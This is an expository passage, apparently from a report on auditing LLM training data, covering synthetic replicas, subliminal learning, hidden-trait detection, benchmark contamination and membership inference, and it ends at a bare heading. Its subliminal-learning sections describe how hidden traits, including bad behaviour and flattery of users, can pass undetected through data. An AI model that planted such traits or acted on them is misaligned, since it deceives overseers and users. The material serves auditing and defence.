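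Groups are harder to protect than individuals because the factor e^(kε) grows with the group's size, k. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) tests for group-level leaks, including from groups of records that share a rare label. Whatever lets an auditor detect 40 similar posts also lets an attacker detect 40 patients with the same rare disease.

### Telling a replica from the original

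Synthetic text can also differ from real text in ways a reader would hardly notice. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 paraphrase human-written texts and trained a small classifier to tell the paraphrases from the originals. This classifier reached a near-perfect AUC of 99.0%. Another that only counted words still reached 76.2%, partly because GPT-4 used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" much more often than the human writers did.

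This is the text version of the general utility test for tables, and here too a bad score doesn't mean that a given count is wrong. Paraphrases that overuse "moreover" could still recommend the dangerous dose just as often as the originals. But an auditor should not use them to study anything that depends on wording. For example, an auditor can't use a replica that is entirely machine-written to estimate how much of the original corpus was machine-written. A content filter might also have a different false alarm rate on the replica than on the real corpus.

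Zhao and colleagues got much closer to the real text by fine-tuning a generator on it. They cut the documents into pieces of at most 64 tokens, gave the generator the beginning of each piece and had it write the rest. The same type of classifier could hardly separate these endings from the real ones, with an AUC of 52.2%. Two sets of real posts by a single blogger differed by about as much, with AUCs between 52.0% and 58.6%. The method suits its purpose of making comparison texts for tests on a model, but it would not give an auditor a private replica, because every synthetic ending follows a real beginning and Zhao and colleagues trained the generator without differential privacy. They also chose short pieces because the generator wrote those better, so the result is weak evidence about whole synthetic documents.

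### Subliminal learning

Some properties of a text affect a model trained on it even though no reader can see them. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait by training on text that a "teacher" model wrote on an unrelated subject. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that hinted at the trait, then trained a student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. When they trained teachers to behave badly, the students picked up the bad behaviour through numbers too.

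Number lists are an unusual kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with paraphrases. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They discarded any paraphrase that another model scored 0.95 or lower for faithfulness, and any that contained words connected to the animal. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and a second copy on paraphrases by a teacher model that had not been given the instruction.

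Two of the five traits transferred strongly. The preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher in the first copy than in the second, and the preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The differences for elephants and wolves were only 2.6 and 2.1 points, and the result for owls could have been chance. The meaning of the sentences made little difference. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

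Full access to a corpus is not enough if the auditor only reads it. An auditor who read all of these paraphrases would have found nothing wrong. Gisler and colleagues compared the words in the two sets and found no pattern that pointed to an animal. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) likewise reports that neither people nor leading language models can reliably spot such signals in a dataset.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes what it writes about everything else. A student that learns to imitate these small changes acquires nearly the same shift. In a copy of the same model, that shift produces a love of cats, but in a different model it may have no such effect, which would explain why subliminal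 learning usually works only when teacher and student are the same model.

It is unclear how much this matters for a large corpus. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the shift was weaker and the trait did not transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title (LoRA is the usual form of low-rank fine-tuning). Its background section notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unknown what kind of training produced the results with GPT-4.1 nano. If the effect does require low-rank training, it is mainly a concern for the smaller collections that developers use in later stages of training, and much less for the trillions of tokens used earlier.

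Some results point the other way. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a modified form of the effect works regardless of which models write the data and which train on it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reproduced a version that needs no text from a teacher. Hu and colleagues selected examples from an existing set of preference data, which is used to teach models which of two answers is better, so that training on the selection made a model flatter its users or behave badly. The effect also carried over to other models.

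### What a replica does to a hidden trait

If the developer's corpus contains a hidden trait of this kind, a replica might lose it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing destroyed the signal. But when Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026) later reworded the prompts in a teacher's data but not its answers, the trait still transferred in many cases. In later experiments by Draganov and colleagues, it survived even when another model paraphrased every example. An auditor therefore can't assume that a paraphrased replica has either kept or lost a hidden trait.

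A replica could also have a trait that the corpus lacks. Gisler and colleagues showed this for paraphrases. Their original sentences had nothing to do with dolphins, and the preference for dolphins came from the model that reworded them. For replicas made by private fine-tuning or private evolution, this is an inference that has not been tested directly. It is especially plausible for private evolution, because an unmodified public model writes every word. An auditor who trained a small model on such a replica to study the corpus's effects might find a quirk of the generator and blame the developer's data. The developer can reduce this risk by naming the generator, so that the auditor can test it directly for unwanted traits.

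### Detecting hidden traits

Several methods from 2026 can find a hidden trait even when nobody knows beforehand what it is. One of them, SALVE, by Hu, Koyejo and Potts, works on the data. It relies on a mathematical result that, of all possible instructions, the one given to the teacher (the model that generated the data) fits the teacher's output best. SALVE first searches for a vector that makes the data as probable as possible when used in place of an instruction. It then prompts the model to put this vector into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. In 20 runs on number lists from animal-loving teachers, 18 of the recovered instructions named the right animal. Seven other methods, which searched directly for a text, never named it.

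Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look at the weights instead. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare how the weights change. Skills such as arithmetic or summarising news affect some of the changes more than others, while a trait that the teacher adds to everything should appear in all of them to about the same degree. Software isolates this common part, and the researchers then exaggerate it and see what the model talks about. In their tests the trait was a hidden preference for an animal, and with enough exaggeration the model mentioned that animal even when answering questions about other subjects. The method always returns some common direction, whether or not it is a trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in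 one model with 7 billion weights.

An auditor who has the weights but not the data might use the approach in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which identifies the trait from how low-rank fine-tuning changed the student. Hadley and Gultepe found traces of the trait in the average gradient that a dataset produces. This worked when they had biased the teacher by changing its internal values directly, which is less likely than biasing it with an ordinary instruction.

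None of these methods needs the whole corpus. SALVE used 10,000 examples per dataset, so a random sample of that size would probably be enough if one teacher had written the entire collection. If the teacher had written only a small part, the auditor would want a separate sample from that part. A replica is a poor substitute for either sample, because SALVE searches for the instruction that best explains the text it is given, and a replica's text comes from its own generator.

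## Can benchmark contamination be found by searching part of a corpus?

A high score on a safety test is evidence of safe behaviour only if the model did not learn the answers beforehand. Suppose the developer in the painkiller case advertises that its chatbot gave safe answers to 98% of the 500 questions in a public test of medical advice. If the corpus contained those questions and their answers, the chatbot may have memorised them, and it could still recommend the dangerous dose to a parent who asks about something the test left out. Researchers call a standard test of this kind a benchmark. Contamination means that its questions, or close equivalents, are in the training data.

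Contamination affects safety benchmarks too. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the report on a filter that detects attacks on chatbots, describes a search of the filter's training data for benchmark texts. The data overlapped with 10% of one set of test attacks, because both contained the same publicly known phrases that attackers wrap around harmful requests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply in the month before the paper appeared, in November.

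### Matching runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. Software looks for a test question in a corpus by cutting the question into overlapping n-grams and searching for each one. A 22-word question, for example, contains ten 13-word runs. Whoever sets up the search chooses how long the runs are and how many must match.

Searching for short runs of matching text causes false alarms. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro team at first compared runs of four characters, which removed 92–96% of the candidate training examples. The right length also depends on the language. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, one general-purpose tokenizer splits an Arabic word into 4.17 tokens on average, so a run of eight tokens covers fewer than two words.

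Even a long match is not always a leak, because benchmarks can contain common text, such as verses from the Quran or standard instructions. In one part of Jais 3's training data, 111,089 lines matched a benchmark, but 86% of them matched only text of this kind. One such item matched 11,485 documents.

The method also misses reworded copies. Suppose the medical test includes the question "A child weighing 12 kilograms has a fever. What is the largest single dose of paracetamol that her parents can safely give?" A parent in the corpus writes in a forum post, "My toddler is burning up and weighs 12 kg. How much paracetamol is it safe to give her at once?", and somebody replies with the correct dose. A model that learns the reply has learned the answer to the test question. But the two questions do not share two consecutive words, so a search for runs of words will not find the post.

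### Comparing meanings

A search that compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the texts' meanings, can find it. Software compares two such lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and it is usually much lower for unrelated texts. The forum post and the test question would probably score high. Unfortunately, so would a question about a child of 20 kilograms, which has a different answer. The search therefore produces only candidates, and a person or a language model has to judge them.

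In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) measured how reliable the various methods are. Xin compared 16 collections of maths problems for training language models with six maths benchmarks. Two reviewers judged 594 possible matches without knowing which methods had flagged them. The table gives the results for the 146 pairs that Xin set aside for the final test. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real matches, and recall is the share of real matches that the method flagged.

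| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies only | 100% | 7% |
| Exact copies or heavy n-gram overlap | 70% | 30% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Candidates judged by a language model | 98% | 98% |

In a separate check of 80 training problems, the 0.80 threshold would have removed 59, at least 52 of them wrongly. Maths is hard for embeddings because many problems differ only in their numbers. The language model did very well, but recall was measured only on pairs that the software had proposed as candidates, so a copy that every method missed would not lower any method's recall.

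*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a compromise, an n-gram search that also matches passages with different numbers or words of similar meaning. In FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark questions, and the softer search flagged 36 more. The softer search would probably still miss the forum post, because its sentences are structured differently from those in the test question.

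### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used embeddings to search the public training data of Olmo 3. They searched a 1% random sample of the pretraining data (the vast body of text used in the first stages of training) and all of the roughly 2.4 million examples used in the later stages. They looked for exact duplicates of test questions and for semantic duplicates, which they define as texts that would teach a model enough to solve the test question, whatever the wording.

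The results differed greatly between the four benchmarks. At least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic had exact duplicates in the later training data, which the Olmo team has since corrected. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for every question in MBPP, which asks for short Python programs, and for 75.9% of the competition programming problems in CodeForces. They found no exact or semantic duplicates for MuSR's murder mysteries.

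For the two programming benchmarks, the researchers ranked the training texts by similarity to each test question and kept the top 0.1%. They gave 100 of these from each of five datasets to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which decided whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked the pairs Flash had accepted. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, Flash recognised at least 96% of the exact and equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Flash missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

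Spiesberger and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds, but false positives could make the CodeForces figure too high. A question counts as affected if the models accept at least one of its candidates as a duplicate. If they wrongly accepted 1 in 100, a question with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would have a 63% chance of being counted as affected. The second check should reduce this error. The error hardly matters for MBPP, because about 40% of the candidates were duplicates.

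The definition of a duplicate is also very broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts posed different problems that the same algorithm solves. In one MBPP pair, the test problem is to write a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and the training text is a few lines of code in another language with the same formula. Most people would call training on that text learning the subject rather than seeing the test in advance.

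N-gram filters catch few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters to the confirmed pairs, and the best one caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. Together, the filters caught 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

### How duplicates change a score

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR's 250 mysteries, with worked solutions from a stronger model. The duplicates were new stories with the same underlying logic. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as when they trained the model on exact copies. It rose equally on the other half of the mysteries, for which the model had seen no duplicates. Training on texts that merely had similar embeddings made little difference.

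Results on the other benchmarks were less consistent. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Duplicates of MBPP questions raised accuracy by 9 points on those questions and by 7 on the other MBPP questions. They also raised it by 12 points on a different programming benchmark, so the model had probably improved at programming in general.

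In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training examples, at a rate of 4 in 10,000 for each affected mystery. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unaffected mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates. The rate comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks are very common. It is less natural for MuSR, for which the search had found no duplicates. The experiment shows how contamination at this rate could affect benchmark scores, but not how often it happens.

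Even after an auditor drops the contaminated questions, the model's score will be too high if duplicates also raise its score on the remaining questions. A new set of questions on the same subject, written by other people, is a better check.

Developers can also raise a benchmark score without duplicates in the training data. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, selected web documents whose word frequencies resembled those of seven benchmarks. A small model trained on the selection averaged 62.5% on those benchmarks, compared with 58.9% for one trained on random documents. The average on four other benchmarks hardly changed. Most of the gain remained after Kim and colleagues removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark.

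### What a 1% sample can show

An auditor who has a random 1% of the documents in a corpus, and a search that recognises every match, can estimate the number of matching documents in the whole corpus by multiplying the number in the sample by 100. If 50 documents in the sample match, the corpus contains about 5,000 matching documents, with a 95% range of roughly 3,600 to 6,400.

Multiplying the number of affected test questions found in a 1% sample by 100 does not give the number in the whole corpus, because questions with many copies are more likely to appear in the sample. A question with copies in c documents has a 1 − 0.99^c chance of appearing, which is 1% for one document, 39% for 50 and 95% for 300.

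Two corpora could each contain 500 documents that match questions from the 500-question medical test. Corpus A has one copy of every question, while corpus B has 50 copies of each of ten questions and none of the others. A 1% sample of either would contain about five matching documents. These would cover about five different questions if the sample came from corpus A and about four if it came from corpus B, where each of the ten questions has a 39% chance of appearing in the sample. The auditor would see nearly the same thing in both cases, although corpus A contains the entire test and corpus B only 2% of it.

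The auditor could tell the two corpora apart if the developer reported how many copies of each matching question the whole corpus contains. Each question found in the sample would then count as 1/(1 − 0.99^c) affected questions, where c is its number of copies in the whole corpus. That is 100 for a question with one copy and about 2.5 for a question with 50. The estimates would be 5 × 100 = 500 for corpus A and 4 × 2.5 = 10 for corpus B. But a developer who can count the copies of five questions can just as easily search for all 500, which would make the sample unnecessary.

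*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its models, shows how large the error can be. Nvidia searched the data for the later training stages and removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data. These matched 6% of the benchmark questions it had checked, an average of 11 examples per affected question. If each example matched one question, a 1% sample would have contained matches for at most about 0.65% of the questions, and fewer if some questions had many more copies than others. Multiplying 0.65% by 100 to estimate the share for all the data would have given 65% instead of 6%.

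A sample can still prove that contamination exists. If Spiesberger and colleagues had searched 1% of the data in which they found the ZebraLogic puzzles, they would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 495 or more copied puzzles. They would have found about five on average, and one puzzle with its solution is enough to show that the test had leaked.

Finding no duplicates in a sample proves much less than finding some. The 1% pretraining sample contained no duplicates of MuSR mysteries, but that result rules out only totals above about 300 in the full corpus. All 250 mysteries could still have a copy in the other 99%, though the sample would have only an 8% chance of missing every one. If the corpus contained the whole benchmark as a single file, the sample would miss it 99 times in 100. An auditor therefore cannot use a sample to certify that a corpus is free of contamination.

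### Searching the whole corpus

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) searched all of the roughly 62 million documents in their corpus for n-grams from nine benchmarks. They found 243 matching documents, about four in a million, which affected 517 test questions. A 1% sample would have contained about two of these documents on average, with a 9% chance of containing none. The table shows the chance of detecting contamination from each benchmark with such a sample.

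| Benchmark | Matching documents | Affected questions | Chance that a 1% sample contains a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117 | 322 | 69% |
| HellaSwag | 73 | 82 | 52% |
| ARC-Challenge | 23 | 29 | 21% |
| ARC-Easy | 21 | 37 | 19% |
| CSQA | 9 | 34 | 9% |
| PIQA | 7 | 8 | 7% |
| WinoGrande | 3 | 3 | 3% |
| SocialIQA | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 | 1 | 1% |

For most of the benchmarks, an auditor with a 1% sample would probably have seen no contamination. Even the full search found only exact and nearly exact copies, so the true number of affected questions may be higher.

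Searches of DCLM, another web corpus, show a similar contrast. In a sample of up to a million documents, Kim and colleagues found matches for 0.64% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.08% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched 17 terabytes of DCLM text and found matches for 27.7% of MMLU questions and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge questions. In 83% of the cases they flagged, the correct answer appeared with the question, in the benchmark's own format.

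The two searches used different data and rules. Kim and colleagues counted a question if a single run of 13 words matched, while Xu and colleagues required matches for at least 80% of its 50-character runs. Since one matching run is usually easier to find, the size of the sample probably explains most of the difference.

For large benchmarks, Xu and colleagues sampled the test instead of the corpus, picking 1,000 questions and searching all the text for each one. The 27.7% figure for MMLU is therefore accurate to within about 2.8 percentage points, however many copies of each question there are. An auditor who wants to know what share of a test has leaked should also sample the questions and ask the developer to search the whole corpus for them.

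The computing time needed to search a corpus is a weak reason for a developer to refuse. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine, and they estimate that 75 machines could have done it in 19 hours. Once the text is indexed, counting the occurrences of a phrase takes seconds.

Embedding searches need more resources to prepare, and Spiesberger and colleagues did not have enough to cover all of Olmo 3's pretraining data. But some developers already have the necessary index. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes an embedding index of 994 million documents, which the team built to find source material for synthetic text. One machine handles about 19 queries a second, so it could look up all 500 questions of the medical test in about half a minute.

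### Searching a synthetic replica

A synthetic replica can neither prove nor rule out that the corpus contained exact copies of test questions. Paraphrasing changes the wording of a leaked question, and a differentially private generator will probably not reproduce it, so finding no copy in the replica is very weak evidence that the corpus had none. Finding a copy doesn't prove that the corpus contained it, because the language model that wrote the replica may have memorised the benchmark from its own training data.

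A paraphrased replica without a privacy guarantee might preserve the meaning of leaked questions, and an embedding search could then find them. To confirm that the questions came from the corpus, the auditor would have to ask the developer for the original documents.

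## Can tests on the model show what it was trained on?

An auditor who can't search the corpus may still be able to test the model for traces of a text. In the painkiller case, the auditor has a forum thread that recommends the dangerous dose and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. Deciding this from the model's outputs is called membership inference. A text is "used" if it was in the training data and "unused" otherwise.

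Most such tests need grey-box access because they rely on the probability the model gives each token of a text. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so the model should predict that text slightly better than a similar one it wasn't trained on.

### Loss, Min-K% and reference models

The simplest sign that a model was trained on a text is a low loss on that text. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A low loss is weak evidence on its own, because models also predict simple or common sentences well without having trained on them. One correction, called zlib after a compression program, compares the loss with how far the program can shrink the text, since simple and repetitive texts shrink the most.

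The Min-K% score uses only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Even an easy text usually contains a few words that a model would not expect unless it had trained on them. Suppose the thread includes the sentence "The nurse gave my son two spoonfuls of purple syrup", each word is one token, and the model gives these probabilities:

| The | nurse | gave | my | son | two | spoonfuls | of | purple | syrup |
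|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.20 |

With K = 20, only the two least probable of the ten words count, "purple" and "nurse". The score is

(ln 0.001 + ln 0.02) / 2 = (−6.91 − 3.91) / 2 = −5.41.

A score closer to zero is stronger evidence that the text was used in training. If training on the thread had raised the probability of "purple" to 0.02, the score would have risen by 1.5, to −3.91, while the loss would have fallen by only 0.3, from 2.66 to 2.36.

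The auditor sees only one of these scores and doesn't know what the other would have been. Reference models can provide an estimate. The tester trains many models similar to the audited one, some with the thread in their data and some without, and records each model's loss on the thread. Suppose the losses average 2.45 with the thread and 2.50 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups, and the audited model's loss is 2.43. If the losses follow a normal distribution, a loss of 2.43 is about 2.5 times as likely for a model that trained on the thread. An auditor who started at even odds would then put the chance of use at 71%, which is too low to support an accusation.

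### Results for single texts

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well membership inference can work. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and each trained on a random half of a fixed pool of web text. With 128 reference models per test and ordinary training (one pass through an amount of text suited to the model's size), the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Using 256 reference models hardly improved it. Repeating data had a larger effect, raising the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model trained twice on half of its data instead of once on all of it.

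Few outside auditors could match these results. They would need to know the model's design, have data much like the developer's, and pay to train dozens of models.

Tests that need less computation do worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six of them in *CheckMIABench*, including loss, zlib and Min-K%, on Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. They took a copy of each model saved shortly before the end of its first pass through the data, and compared texts it had already trained on with texts it had not yet reached. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups should differ only in whether the model had trained on them. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, the AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. The margins of error were about ±0.025, so a very small effect is still possible.

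*Excess Separability* (2026) gives two likely reasons why it is hard to tell from tests whether a model was trained on a particular document. A model that sees each document about once in a vast corpus retains little trace of it, and near-duplicates make it harder to distinguish documents that were used from those that weren't. For example, if someone quoted a forum thread on another site, the model may have learned the thread's contents even though the developer never collected the thread itself.

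Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results in *OLMo-Detect*, which tested Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in sizes of up to 32 billion weights. They matched texts used in training with unused texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. Of 15 tests that need no labelled examples, zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, did best, with an average AUC of 0.68. On pretraining text, zlib reached only 0.59 and Min-K% 0.57.

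Curated maths problems were much easier to detect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems used in a later stage of Olmo 2's training, the better tests averaged 0.88, and zlib reached 0.99 with the largest model. The number of times each problem appeared in training did not explain the difference. Membership inference may therefore work for some of the small collections that developers use late in training. But on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site more like the parents' forum, the same tests averaged 0.61.

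### Old texts and new texts

Earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, often because they compared old texts with new ones. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as used in training and articles from after 2023 as unused. The two groups also differ in subject and vocabulary. Wang and colleagues recount an experiment in which a classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, identified 94.7% of the old articles at a false-positive rate of 5%. This was far better than the best published membership test on the same benchmark. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore show only that a test can recognise old articles.

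Researchers call such a difference between the two groups a distribution shift. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a review from November, found that such shifts were still a recurring problem.

An auditor cannot correct for the shift by subtracting a fixed amount, because the shift raises the scores of some tests and lowers those of others. Shi and colleagues repeated their tests with training texts picked at random instead of matched to the unused texts. On web pages about maths, the AUC of a test based on loss rose by 0.29, while the AUC of the zlib test fell by 0.31. The largest change for any test was 0.42.

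Cleaning the data can also cause a shift. Researchers often remove every held-out document that overlaps with the training data but leave similar overlaps within the training data. The held-out set then has fewer widely copied texts. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some parts of a benchmark made this way, without using the model.

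### Pooling a whole collection

Dataset inference asks whether the developer used a whole collection, such as all the posts on the parents' forum. It can succeed where tests of single texts fail, because random differences between texts average out. Suppose used posts score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than unused ones on average. For single posts, this gives an AUC of only 0.53. But with n posts in each group, the expected gap between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is

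0.1 × √(n/2).

With 1,000 posts in each group, this is 2.2, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 80 tests. With 4,000 posts in each group, it is 4.5, which would almost never happen by chance.

The software calculates several membership scores for each text. It uses some of the texts to learn how much weight to give each score, then compares the weighted scores of the remaining suspect texts with those of a held-out set of comparable texts known to be unused. The result is a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the developer had not used the collection.

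The held-out set must come from the same distribution as the suspect texts, because the calculation does not show why the averages differ. If the held-out posts had more spelling mistakes, the model might predict them slightly worse for that reason alone. A gap of a tenth of a standard deviation would then lead to a false accusation, and adding more posts would make the accusation look more certain.

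Zhao and colleagues showed that dataset inference can easily produce false positives. They collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran the test on two sets of the remaining posts, using one as the suspect set and the other as the held-out set. Although the model had trained on neither, the test wrongly identified the suspect set as training data at all five settings they tried, from 5 to 25 passages per post, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

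They explain that each post has its own topic and vocabulary, so even randomly chosen groups of posts differ a little. Clustering probably made this worse, because a test that treats passages from the same post as independent gives p-values that are too small. Zhao and colleagues add that a dishonest author could supply an unsuitable held-out set to win a copyright claim.

An auditor who suspects that a developer trained a model on a benchmark's practice questions might use the benchmark's test questions as the held-out set. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried this with three sizes of Olmo 2. For every size, dataset inference wrongly flagged the practice questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading comprehension test, as training data. Dataset inference can also miss real use, as it did in seven medical models, where it never detected the practice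 questions of MedQA-USMLE, a medical exam benchmark.

### Synthetic held-out sets

A matching held-out set rarely exists, so Zhao and colleagues generate one. They fine-tune a generator on part of the suspect collection and have it complete passages from the rest. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the synthetic endings as the held-out set. The generator has to imitate the texts closely. When they used GPT-4's paraphrases instead, which a classifier could recognise almost perfectly, the method missed collections that the model had trained on.

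Even good synthetic endings differ slightly from real ones, so Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses membership scores from the audited model. Training on the real endings would have changed the model's probabilities but not the text, so if the membership scores improve the classification, the developer probably trained the model on the collection.

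Suppose the text-only classifier gives a synthetic ending a 54% chance of being synthetic and its real counterpart 46%, a gap of 8 points. The combined classifier gives them 57% and 44%, a gap of 13 points. The extra 5 points count as evidence of use in training. The method averages this increase over 1,000 pairs and tests whether the average is greater than zero.

Generators tend to write simpler text than people do, so the audited model may predict the synthetic endings better than the real ones. The combined classifier could wrongly count this difference as evidence of use. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by restricting the weights so that only better predictions of the real endings count.

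On the blog posts, the method distinguished the used set (p = 0.01) from the unused one (p = 0.13). Zhao and colleagues then tested it on 16 parts of The Pile with a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.05, it detected all 16 used sets and flagged none of the 16 unused ones. But with only 16 unused sets, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. Four of the unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so at a threshold of 0.1, which some auditors use, the method would have wrongly flagged them.

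Zarzecki and colleagues independently tested the method on four parts of The Pile and four sizes of Pythia, using the same threshold of 0.1. The table compares the method with ordinary dataset inference.

| Held-out set | Used sets detected | Unused sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Synthetic, made from 2,000 documents | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Synthetic, made from nearly the full collection | 7 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

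When the generator had only 2,000 documents to learn from, the text-only classifier could easily recognise the endings it wrote, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. This obscured the much weaker membership signal. Synthetic held-out sets may therefore help the owner of a large archive, but they are of little use for a benchmark or a small forum. Real unused texts from the same source worked better than either synthetic set.

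### How much of a collection was used

A copyright dispute may depend on how much of a collection the developer used. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) estimate this share in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* by extending the idea of a synthetic held-out set. They treat the suspect set as a mixture of used and unused items and look for scores that are common among unused items but rare in the suspect set.

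Suppose that 20% of the synthetic items score below a threshold, but only 8% of the suspect items do. If synthetic items score like real unused ones, about 20% of any unused suspect items should also score that low. At most 8/20, or 40%, of the suspect items can then be unused, so the developer must have trained on at least 60%.

Łapacz and colleagues tested the method only on image generators. With 1,000 suspect images, the average error was 6 to 13 percentage points for four models that build an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. For a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it, the error was 22 to 28 points. They did not test it on collections the developer had not used at all, so the results don't show how often it would falsely report some use. Language models would probably be harder to test, since the membership signal in ordinary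 pretraining text is so weak.

### Models that return only text

Many commercial developers hide token probabilities, so auditors have to rely on the model's answers. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded. They showed each model a passage with three paraphrases, in all 24 orders, and asked it to pick the original. They then compared its success on books published before its training cutoff with its success on later books. For passages behind the publisher's paywall, this comparison gave an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o.

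This comparison of old and new texts has the same weakness as WikiMIA. As a check, Rosenblat and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4o Mini, whose training data end at the same date, and got an AUC of only 0.56. They argue that a difference in period alone would have raised both models' scores. But a smaller model may also be worse at detecting that difference, just as it may memorise less. Only 18% of the paragraphs in the GPT-4o test came from later books, so the comparison probably depends on a few titles. The result is a good reason to ask OpenAI to search its corpus for the books, but it doesn't prove they are there.

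*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well a model predicts selected words in a document, first without and then with extracts from similar documents in the same collection. The extracts usually help with unfamiliar text but can interfere with text the model has memorised. On 11 open models, the test separated collections used in training from unused ones with an average AUC of 0.95, although the unused collections were again newer.

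The method worked much less well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, collections that the developers had very probably used scored about the same as material from 2026. Lau and colleagues accept that such evidence cannot by itself prove that a developer used particular data.

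### Controlling false accusations

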